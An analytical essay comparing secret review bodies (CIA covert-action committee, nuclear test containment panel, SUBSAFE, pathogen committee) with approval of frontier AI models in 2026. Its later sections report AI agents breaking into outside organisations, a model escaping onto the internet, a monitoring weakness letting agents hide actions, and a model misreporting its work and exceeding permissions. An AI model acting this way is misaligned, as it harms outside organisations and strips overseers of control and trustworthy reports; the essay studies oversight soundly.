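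In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and got access to the group's records, which Congress had never seen. *The President's Office*, a chapter of the Church Committee's final report, says that the CIA had undertaken several thousand covert action projects since 1961. The 40 Committee and its predecessors had considered only 14% of them individually. An internal CIA study gave a similar figure for 1962, when the group separately approved 86 of 550 projects.

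This figure matters more than the approval rate, because a committee cannot refuse a project that it never sees:

```
Share of all projects refused = share submitted × share of those refused

Refuses 10% of what it sees     14% × 10% = 1.4%
Refuses 50% of what it sees     14% × 50% = 7%
```

A committee that refused half of its cases would look very strict, yet it would still have stopped only 7% of the CIA's projects.

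The CIA attributed the low share of projects reviewed, about a quarter according to its 1972 manual, to the way it divided its work. The committee might approve a propaganda programme as a whole, while the CIA kept a separate project for each media contact it used, and all of those would count as unreviewed. This is a reasonable defence, and the Church Committee accepted that the unreviewed projects were of the kind the CIA considered cheap and low in risk.

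However, the CIA's classification could be wrong, and a harmless project could become dangerous. The CIA recruited an agent code-named QJ/WIN to find people with criminal connections in Europe, and later considered using him in a project to keep an assassination capability ready. Several senior CIA officials testified that this and similar projects fell within general policy approved at a higher level, but the National Security Council had apparently approved none of them specifically. A general approval is therefore a weak safeguard unless somebody checks what staff do under it.

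A president could also bypass the committee. In 1970, on President Nixon's instructions, the CIA tried to promote a military coup in Chile, and nobody brought the plan before the 40 Committee. Honest classification of small projects would not have brought this major operation to the members' attention.

### How the committee handled what it saw

The committee's members questioned, amended and sometimes rejected proposals. They also sometimes overrode the director's objections and told the CIA to carry out an operation it did not want. They met in person to discuss major new ventures, including nine times in 1975 to discuss Angola.

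Committee members settled routine business by telephone, usually with a quick check instead of a discussion. Experts at the State Department or the CIA, and even the American ambassador in the country concerned, might never hear about a sensitive proposal. Annual reviews of continuing operations were little more than a formality, and some operations lasted 20 to 25 years. The Church Committee thought some, such as those in Italy, might end only when somebody exposed them.

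The committee also existed to protect the president. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, described it as a "circuit-breaker" that kept failed operations from exploding in the president's face. Before 1969, members apparently did not routinely send the president all their approvals. Protecting the president in this way conflicts with careful review, because people who want to be able to deny a decision have good reason not to record clearly who made it.

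### What Congress and President Ford changed

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required the president to certify that each covert operation was important to national security, and the CIA to inform six congressional committees. The CIA said it then began grouping together the projects it had not submitted individually, and sending them to the president for approval and to Congress for information. Outsiders therefore learned something about projects the 40 Committee had not considered. But the CIA's director did not feel obliged to tell Congress before an operation began.

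In February 1976, President Ford replaced the 40 Committee with a more senior group that included the Secretaries of State and Defense. The group would advise him on each operation and report any dissents, but he would make the decision himself. It could act only after a formal meeting, with the Attorney General and the budget director attending as observers.

The budget director's presence was useful because his office already had some control over the money. The CIA had agreed not to use its reserve fund, which paid for many covert operations, without the budget office's approval. The office seldom refused a request, but it reduced the amounts often enough that the CIA prepared its case carefully. Before 1976, however, the office had no representative on the 40 Committee and often saw a request only after the committee had approved the operation.

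Ford's order still left gaps. The CIA could approve small projects itself, and the order apparently did not require the new group to review human espionage or counterintelligence, which can have the same effects as covert action. For example, if the CIA pays a dissident leader for information, the money also supports his cause.

### Looking outside the file

The judges and the 40 Committee sometimes questioned weak arguments. They were much less able to notice an omitted fact or project, because nothing in their papers pointed to it. The Inspector General and the Church Committee found these gaps because they had the authority to examine records that the applicants had not submitted. Both investigated long after the decisions. The full Woods audit came 20 years after the FBI adopted the procedures, and the 29 wiretaps and searches it examined had already ended.

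An AI company could make this kind of check routine. Its reviewers should check claims against the original records and also sample decisions that nobody referred to them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, can rule on a doubtful case only if it learns of the doubt.

For Larch 2, the reviewers could draw a random sample of 20 changes every three months from those that staff had classed as too minor for review. If a tenth of these changes should have gone to the approvers, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewers should draw the sample from logs of which models and tools are running, because a list prepared by the product team could leave out the same changes the team had failed to submit.

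## How secret panels have judged physical and biological hazards

Surveillance judges seldom learned whether they had approved an application they should have refused. Panels that review physical hazards sometimes find out within hours, such as when they approve a nuclear test and it leaks radioactive material. Where somebody kept the results, they are better evidence of how well the panel judged than the surveillance cases can provide.

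### Trinity and Castle Bravo

In 1942, Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the American atomic bomb, asked whether an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview, quoted by the user undefined314 on an internet physics forum, that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who showed that this could not happen.

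Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report in 1946. The reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. Each nitrogen nucleus gains this much energy per second:

```
Gain = ½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV

N         nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹
σ         target area that one nucleus presents to another
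v         average speed at which two nuclei approach each other
17.7 MeV  energy assumed for each reaction (MeV = million electronvolts)
```

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists assumed that any two that touched would fuse. They also assumed that all the energy would stay where the reaction released it. Even so, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were less than three times the gains. Only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to that temperature. In so large a volume, the escaping radiation would also take extra energy from the hot electrons, and the physicists thought this extra loss would stop the reaction.

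The argument was cautious because its assumptions exaggerated the danger. The report still called further work "highly desirable", since the reasoning was complicated and had little experimental support. Bethe recalled 45 years later that the work had put the question "really at rest". The report came a year after the Trinity test, so it can't have been the basis for approving the test.

Everyone who checked the calculation belonged to the secret project, and Teller both raised the worry that the atmosphere might ignite and helped write the answer. Nobody asked the people of New Mexico, where the test took place, whether they accepted the risk. The atmosphere did not ignite, but this is weak evidence that the review was good, because the outcome would have been the same if the argument had been flawed.

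Nine years later, the weapons programme got another calculation badly wrong. Its designers expected the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, to yield about 6,000 kilotons. It yielded 15,000, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress. The designers knew that the lithium-6 in the fuel would produce tritium, which fuses easily. They treated the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, as almost inert, but fast neutrons split it and made tritium as well. The fallout covered a larger area than expected and, because the weather forecast was wrong, drifted in an unexpected direction. It reached inhabited islands 100 miles away and gave all 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness.

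The Trinity physicists assumed the worst about a reaction that nobody had measured. The Bravo designers instead assumed that an unmeasured reaction would hardly matter, and the safety case for Larch 2 makes the same mistake if it assumes, before anybody has tested it, that trained biologists would gain little from the model.

### The panel for underground tests

After the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the United States tested only underground. In December 1970, a test called Baneberry burst through the surface in Nevada, and monitors tracked its radioactive debris as far as the Canadian border. The government suspended testing for seven months. It also reorganised an existing review panel, added geologists and groundwater experts, and renamed it the Containment Evaluation Panel.

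*Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the 1989 report, describes the panel. It had a chairman and up to 11 members. Six represented the weapons laboratories, a defence agency, the US Geological Survey and a research institute, and the others were specialists. A test went through these steps:

1. The laboratory that wanted the test chose a provisional site. The Geological Survey looked for features that had caused leaks before, such as faults, wet clay and rock that gives off carbon dioxide.
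2. The laboratory drilled the hole, analysed samples and wrote a standard dossier, called a prospectus. It covered the geology, the plan for plugging the hole and the largest yield the device could credibly produce, which determined how deep to bury it.
3. The laboratory presented the plan to the panel, and members questioned it. The panel's rules forbade them to consider cost, schedule or the purpose of the test.
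4. Each member gave a judgement and a category: A for high confidence that the test would not leak, B for less but still adequate confidence, C for some doubt, or "unable to categorize". The panel took no vote.
5. The chairman summarised the judgements for the manager of the test site, who decided whether to request permission to detonate. Every member's statement and category went into the permanent request.
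6. On the day before the test, the laboratory reported whether crews had plugged the hole as planned, and it and the contractors confirmed this in writing.

The panel recorded each member's judgement separately, so a majority could not hide a minority's doubts. The panel could only advise, but by 1989 no request had gone forward with a C from any member. A single C may therefore have worked as a veto, and members who knew this might have hesitated to give one. The panel did turn down the first site for a test called Riola, and the laboratory moved the test.

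### How well the ratings predicted leaks

The panel counted a test as contained if nobody could detect radioactivity outside the site and there was no unexpected release inside it. By this definition, four of more than 200 tests failed between 1971 and 1988. The first four rows of this table are those failures:

| Test | Ratings beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Camphor, 1971 | Six in the top category | Gas eroded the seals in a tunnel |
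| Diagonal Line, 1971 | All A except one B | Gas seeped out and monitors detected it off site |
| Riola, 1980 | Eight A | A plug failed, and monitors detected radioactivity off site |
| Agrini, 1984 | Seven A, two B | Gas escaped through the rubble above the explosion |
| Midas Myth, 1984 | Nine A | The ground collapsed and injured staff, one of whom later died of complications |

No member had given any of these tests a C. The panel had thought a late seep from Diagonal Line very likely but expected it to be too weak to detect off site. Officials went ahead because they judged the test worth the risk. Agrini's two Bs were due to a new method of plugging the hole, but the gas escaped by another route.

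A failure rate of about 2% is good for such violent explosions. It suggests that "high confidence" meant something like 98%, although the panel's guidelines never gave a number. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that "adequate" confidence could mean a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a million chance of a leak. The published record doesn't give the ratings for most of the successful tests, so readers can't use it to check whether tests rated B leaked more often than those rated A.

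An AI company's approvers could record their own categories with little effort, but they would learn slowly from them. A body that decides on six releases a year would need more than 30 years to collect 200 results. Its members would learn faster if they also predicted smaller events, such as whether a red team will break Larch 2's filters within a month.

The definition of success also allowed some bad outcomes. The Midas Myth test counted as contained because no radioactivity escaped. In 1986, the Mighty Oak test destroyed $32 million of equipment, and staff deliberately released 36,000 curies of radioactivity to ventilate the tunnel. That release accounted for two-thirds of all the radioactivity that underground tests had released since Baneberry, but it didn't count as a failure either.

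### Releases before and after Baneberry

| Underground tests | Radioactivity released (curies) |
|---|---|
| Three large leaks in 1962 | 14,800,000 |
| Baneberry, 1970 | 6,700,000 |
| 26 other tests, 1958–1970 | 3,800,000 |
| All releases, 1971–1988 | 54,000 |

The total released before the new panel was about 470 times the total released after it. This comparison overstates the panel's effect, because four tests account for 85% of the earlier figure. Three of those took place in 1962, when the United States was still exploding bombs in the open air and cared less about underground leaks. But the 26 smaller leaks alone released about 70 times as much as all the later tests combined. A person who had stood at the worst point on the site's boundary for every test after Baneberry would have received extra radiation equal to about 32 minutes of natural exposure.

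The panel deserves only part of the credit. From 1976, the United States limited its tests to 150 kilotons. Engineers also learned to avoid saturated clay, and construction crews stopped gas from leaking along the cables that ran down the hole.

### What the laboratories did not show

The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Caging the Dragon* (1995) gives a less tidy account of the panel. The book consists mainly of interviews by James Carothers, who had chaired the panel since 1971. Joe Hearst, an observer from the Livermore laboratory, described rehearsals at which staff decided what to leave out of their presentations because it might prompt questions. They kept some slides as "backup" and showed them only if a member asked. One member, Bob Brownlee, habitually asked for the slides he had not seen. Evan Jenkins, a geologist on the panel, complained that the laboratories usually showed only one of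 two cross-sections of the rock.

The panel also trusted the stated maximum yield and the laboratory's assurance that crews would build what it had described. Contractors inspected the work, but panel members did not normally inspect it themselves. Tom Scolman, a former test director, thought the panel would probably prevent another large leak unless a designer misjudged a yield by a factor of two or three. He considered such an error very unlikely, though the Bravo test had exceeded its predicted yield by a factor of 2.5.

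Brownlee once thought he could design a test that was much more likely to fail and still get straight As for it, if the chairman and another veteran conspired with him. He expected this to become easier as experienced members retired. John Rambo, who made presentations to the panel, said that some of his calculations frightened him, yet tests now passed "like a train running past the station". A long run of successes had probably made the members less curious, even though the explosions were as dangerous as before.

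The people interviewed still mostly valued the panel. Billy Hudson, an alternate member, said that designers checked their work because they knew clever people would ask penetrating questions. Another former member recalled that the panel had made a laboratory change a location or a design. But the panel could also have too much influence. Bob Bass of the Sandia laboratory agreed with Carothers that laboratories avoided proposing some experiments because they expected trouble, even though the panel might have found a safe way to do them.

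Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment for the 1989 review because the public worried about safety and secrecy. The office reported radioactive releases from previously unannounced tests, and recommended that the government announce every test, or at least every one that released radioactivity. But the office relied heavily on insiders. Of the 14 people at its workshop on containment, 12, including Carothers, came from the laboratories, government agencies or contractors, and one represented a citizens' group. The office identified no further improvements that would make a leak less likely, although full disclosure of the laboratories' backup slides would have been one.

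### Submarine certification

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies much less on trust. The Navy started it in 1963, after USS Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators concluded that a pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. SUBSAFE covers the parts that keep water out and those that let a flooded submarine return to the surface.

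Its central requirement is what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning a record of a measurement, test or observation that somebody else can verify. A shipyard can't certify a weld without this record, even if the welder is highly skilled. Under the same rule, a safety case could claim that a filter "works well" only if the writer attached the test results.

The Navy also separates three authorities. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule but may choose only among designs that an independent technical authority accepts. A third group checks that the shipyard has followed the requirements. Auditors examine each submarine before it goes to sea and regularly inspect the organisations that build and maintain submarines. OpenAI's proposal to let the head of research and the head of safety each veto a training run has a similar aim, but the Navy's auditors also check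 the physical work and its records.

Navy officials told Congress in 2003 that the service had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. But the earlier period included primitive submarines, and design, training and navigation also improved. The figures are better evidence for the Navy's whole approach to submarine safety than for any one rule.

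SUBSAFE also has a narrow scope. It certifies submarines against flooding and was never meant to prevent a fire like the one an arsonist set on USS Miami in a shipyard in 2012. The Navy decided not to repair the submarine.

### Cleared outsiders and nuclear weapons

In 1990, the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to examine the safety of American nuclear weapons. Sidney Drell of Stanford University chaired the panel, which included John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate. They knew the field, had security clearances and could question the laboratories and the armed services, but none of them ran the weapons programme or made its decisions.

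Their report, published that December, found that new three-dimensional computer simulations showed a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosions in some warheads than designers had believed. As with Castle Bravo, the earlier calculations had left something out. Also, only about a quarter of the stockpile used an explosive designed not to detonate in a fire or crash, even though the laboratories had introduced it in 1979.

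The panel was especially concerned about the Navy's Trident II missile. Its warheads used the older, more sensitive explosive and sat around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. The designers had chosen this arrangement partly to save space and weight, which gave the missile a longer range. An accident while loading it could scatter plutonium or, in the worst case, set off a nuclear explosion. The panel wanted the government to reconsider whether that risk was acceptable.

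Changes followed where they were relatively easy. The Defense Department had already taken the SRAM-A missile off bombers on alert in June 1990, as concern about weapon safety grew. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush stopped keeping armed bombers on alert, mainly because the Cold War was ending. But when the government refurbished the Trident warhead decades later, it kept the more sensitive type of explosive. The panel could tell Congress about a problem that the weapons programme had tolerated, but it could not make anyone fix it.

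### The pathogen committee

Some virologists make viruses more transmissible or more deadly to study how pandemics might begin. In December 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created a committee to review such projects before the department funds them. The committee weighs the scientific benefits against the risk of an accident or misuse, and can recommend that HHS fund a project, fund it with conditions or refuse it. Its members are federal employees, and HHS did not publish their names.

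The funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health, decides which proposals the committee sees. The committee had reviewed only three projects by January 2023, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued its report. Very few projects may have met the definition of a dangerous experiment, or the agency may have failed to refer some that did. As with the CIA's covert operations, we can't tell which from the number of reviews without also counting the proposals that never reached the committee.

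GAO found that the rules did not make clear when researchers should be "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pathogen, so officials could apply them inconsistently. It recommended a clearer standard and told HHS to share more about the review process, including the committee's make-up and expertise. Threats against virologists are a fair reason to withhold members' names, but HHS could still disclose how many members were virologists, how many specialised in laboratory safety, and whether any worked for the agency that funded the research.

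In May 2024, the White House issued a broader policy that covered more pathogens and applied to research funded by any federal agency. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in the meantime. The suspension is not evidence of whether the committee had judged its three cases well.

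### What distinguishes the stronger reviews

| Review | Who wrote the file | Was dissent recorded? | Were outcomes measured? | Did outsiders look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity calculation | The physicists who made it | The report gives caveats but no individual views | Yes, by the test itself | Not before the test |
| Containment Evaluation Panel | The laboratory that wanted the test | Yes, each member's statement and category | Yes, by radiation monitors | Yes, in 1989 |
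| SUBSAFE | Shipyards and contractors | The technical authority can refuse a design | Yes, through audits and losses | Yes, the Columbia accident investigators in 2003 |
| Drell panel | The panel, using government data | One joint report | Hardly, because accidents are so rare | The panel was the outside check |
| Pathogen committee | Researchers and the funding agency | Not in public | No published results | Yes, GAO in 2023 |

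In most of these reviews, people who wanted the project to go ahead wrote the file. The reviews differed more in how well anyone could check it. SUBSAFE's auditors examine the submarine as well as the paperwork, while the containment panel relied on the laboratory's description and on members who thought to ask for the missing slides. The containment panel kept the best record of individual judgements, so its confidence before a test can be compared with the result.

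Some hazards are also easier to measure than others. Radiation monitors detect a leak within hours, but investigators may never trace a stolen virus or an attack planned with Larch 2. People who approve AI models will therefore often have to judge their own work by intermediate results, such as how quickly staff noticed a stolen account.

This record is selective. Baneberry and Thresher prompted investigations because they were public disasters, while decisions that prevented an accident may remain classified or leave no trace. A committee that improved a hundred projects could therefore look worse than it was. Agencies also have reasons to publish flattering totals and keep near misses secret, which can make a committee look better than it was. An AI company could reduce both biases by keeping a complete list of the cases its approvers considered, with their ratings and the changes they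 required, and letting an external reviewer draw a random sample from it.

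## How approval has worked at AI companies and in the US government

AI companies have published nothing about their approvers comparable to the Containment Evaluation Panel's record of each member's judgement. Most of what outsiders know comes from court testimony, journalists, former employees and the companies' own posts, and much of it concerns decisions that went wrong or caused controversy.

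### The Deployment Safety Board

In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the two companies defined levels of ability at which the board had to review a model before its first release or a later deployment. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed.

In 2022, however, Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until the company disbanded it in 2024, described the episode in court in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but was concerned that before its models became more powerful, OpenAI needed a review process that people reliably followed.

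OpenAI may not have been to blame for the test itself. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a *New Yorker* investigation, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had gone ahead anyway. Microsoft had the model and a search engine with users, so it could run the test without the board's cooperation.

OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test from Sam Altman, the chief executive, according to one of several complaints in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Another complaint is that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Toner was a party to the dispute, as one of the directors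 who dismissed Altman in 2023. Altman could also have misunderstood how far the review had got. The joint board's minutes should show what it had approved by then, but neither company has published them.

Tasha McCauley, another of those directors, testified that they had little confidence in the information reaching them. They could legally overrule Altman, the chief executive, but they relied on him to tell them what the safety board had decided. They reversed his dismissal after OpenAI's staff sided with him and Microsoft worked to bring him back.

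Musk's lawyer also claimed that Altman released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, the lawyer said he expected to prove this and asked an expert witness about it. The expert, whom Musk's side was paying, replied that a board could not accept such conduct. Because he was responding to a hypothetical, his opinion isn't evidence that the event took place.

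OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Even if true, this does not address the complaint about the Indian test. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a non-profit into a moneymaking business, so the verdict does not settle what the safety board had approved.

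### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test, so there was no release to approve. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. It is unclear whether the researchers had raised this with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, or whether the test needed the group's approval.

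OpenAI then paused work in stages, starting with research workloads in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August, it paused internal work on Astra, its next model, until that work met stricter security rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

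Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards and looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI had described the kind of evidence it wanted but not what result would be good enough, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded it to continue.

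The changes to monitoring are easier to assess. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to IT之家, OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under these targets, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. California's attorney general says that the Hugging Face attack lasted more than two days, so this would be a large improvement, provided that the monitor detects the trouble.

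OpenAI designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and began releasing the model to selected organisations two days later. It reserved the full cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. This resembles the split release suggested for Larch 2. Outsiders could read Astra's system card and try the restricted version, and a few had tested the model before release, including SecureBio, which had four days. Outsiders could not see what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether anyone had objected.

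Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also did worse at staying within its permissions, as it pushed ahead with tasks without asking and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Comparing a model with its predecessor is easy and catches a decline, but it would miss a fault that both models share.

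Altman described the decision as normal business, saying the model would not have been good for users. Both explanations can be true, since a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a danger. GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor was less than a month old, so OpenAI probably gave up less by withholding the new model than it would have by withholding Astra. Refusing to release a model that customers wanted and only the safety team doubted would be stronger evidence that OpenAI's approvers are independent.

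NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, ending a halt that followed the escape of a model in training onto the internet in September. The article dates the escape to 2 September, but an 11-day halt ending on 1 October fits the date usually given, 20 September.

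OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had first sent teams of AI agents to attack its sandboxes and had fixed the flaws they found. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

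By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which models used tools. It acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases. OpenAI's own managers control these measures, so they can enforce them quickly but can also relax them.

### Anthropic's releases and its pledge to pause

Anthropic published more of its reasoning for one release in June 2026. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true because a model might help a well-funded group make a known weapon without helping it invent a new one.

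A reader can therefore see what the judgement depends on and ask whether a threshold for novel weapons leaves out too much. Anthropic's finding also casts some doubt on any safety case that assumes, as Clymer and colleagues' does, that only novices would gain enough from a model to matter. However, the system card doesn't show which doubts the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer heard, or how they weighed them.

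In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Some of these tests dated back to April, before the June release. It is unclear whether the approvers knew about any of the breaches when they made their decision. If they did not, they decided without important evidence.

Anthropic also became freer to continue in such circumstances when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is, and its rule on pausing lapses when competition is close, which is when commercial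 pressure is strongest.

In August, Anthropic nonetheless halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, so pauses can happen without the pledge. But outsiders no longer have a fixed commitment against which to judge a decision not to pause.

### The US government as approver

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and AI that set up a testing programme for frontier models. Participation was officially voluntary, but Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that in practice the order required companies to get permission before a release. Soon afterwards, the administration revoked public access to Claude Fable 5 because of security fears. OpenAI then appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request.

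The essayist had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. He says the essay does not give OpenAI's views, which suggests he has a connection to OpenAI, a company these decisions affected. He doesn't dispute the danger and thinks the government was right to act. But he complains that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. He expected the officials to refuse every general release of a model as capable as Mythos until they had a standard.

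By his account, the government also lacked expert reviewers. It hired a new head for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its main technical body for testing AI, but senior officials fired him within days. The centre's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period and could not communicate with other agencies.

The refusals ended sooner than he expected, and both companies had released newer frontier models by the end of September. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether those models met a requirement that the earlier ones had failed or whether officials had changed their minds.

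The White House discussed a framework for evaluating cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic. The news site Semafor reported that the government did not plan to publish the details, though it was asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Critics replied that nobody uses secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars.

Semafor's columnist answered that there was not yet much to hide, because the science of AI safety was as immature as aviation safety in the 1920s. He thought the framework's real use was to give the government early knowledge of new AI abilities. Some of that knowledge would help the government attack or defend computer networks, so it had reason to keep the information private. Secrecy also stops a company from training its model on the test questions.

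These are good reasons to keep test questions and results secret, but not the standard. The FISA court works in secret, yet Congress wrote the legal test for its decisions into a public law. The government could likewise publish which abilities concern it, what level of safeguards it expects, who decides and how long they may take. If the framework contains little worth hiding, as the columnist suggests, publishing it would do little harm.

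The limits on GPT-5.6 may have been sensible. Larch 2's reviewers also recommended a narrow release, but they said which doubt it was meant to address, so the developer knew what evidence would justify a wider one. A company that doesn't know the government's objection cannot collect that evidence. Hyperdimensional points out that delay also loses developers money, because they recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Developers also need large-scale public use to improve their safeguards.

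Semafor cites a *Politico* report that the vetting would cover American developers' top products and exempt lower-cost software. If a cheaper model later became as capable as those products, the government would have to drop the exemption or end up refusing models less dangerous than ones it never examined.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the same week the company dismissed three safety researchers. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and been the lead writer of Astra's system card. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describes his essay in *The Atlantic*, which alleged that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without the care its technology required.

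thezvi quotes Robinson's most specific claim. In three and a half years, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. He wants AI companies to hire such people and to work more like nuclear plants, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He also thinks that researchers need new science before building much more capable models, because they do not yet know how to make a model choose safely when nobody is watching.

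Joshua Achiam, a colleague at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". He thought practices that were adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. OpenAI responded that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its real-time monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when it needed to slow down.

Robinson's account is credible because he wrote the documents that informed the public about OpenAI's tests, and because a colleague largely agreed with him. It is better evidence about the company's culture than about any one approval. An investigator trying to find out whether haste led to a wrong decision would need to know which tests staff cut short before a launch and whether the people who approved the launch knew.

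### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his central allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the state accuses the company of misleading consumers and creating a public nuisance, and wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI pay for its violations.

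The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety and obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

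OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It said that since the attack it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also promised to keep working with the attorney general's office. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar break-ins, but that does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

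How much the public knew is disputed. According to the state, OpenAI admitted privately that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR notes is more than the company had disclosed. Without details, nobody can tell how many of these incidents were serious. In September, OpenAI had promised to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Its failure to disclose them all could be consistent with that promise if it was still investigating many of them, but until it publishes them, outsiders who rely on its disclosures will underestimate how often its containment failed.

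### What the public record can settle

| Decision | Who decided | Reasons made public | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft, reportedly against OpenAI's advice | Testimony and press reports, years later | Little beyond the fact of the test |
| OpenAI restarts its largest training run, August 2026 | OpenAI; individuals unknown | General description of the evidence it wanted | Not the results |
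| Release of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's leadership, under its framework | System card and *Path to Astra* | The restricted model, and some tests before release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | OpenAI; individuals unknown | Interviews | Not the model or its tests |
| OpenAI resumes training, October 2026 | OpenAI; individuals unknown | Announcement three weeks later | Some earlier weaknesses, but not the repairs |
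| Release of Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under its policy | System card | The released model |
| Public access to Fable 5 revoked | The Trump administration | Security fears | Neither the standard nor the evidence |
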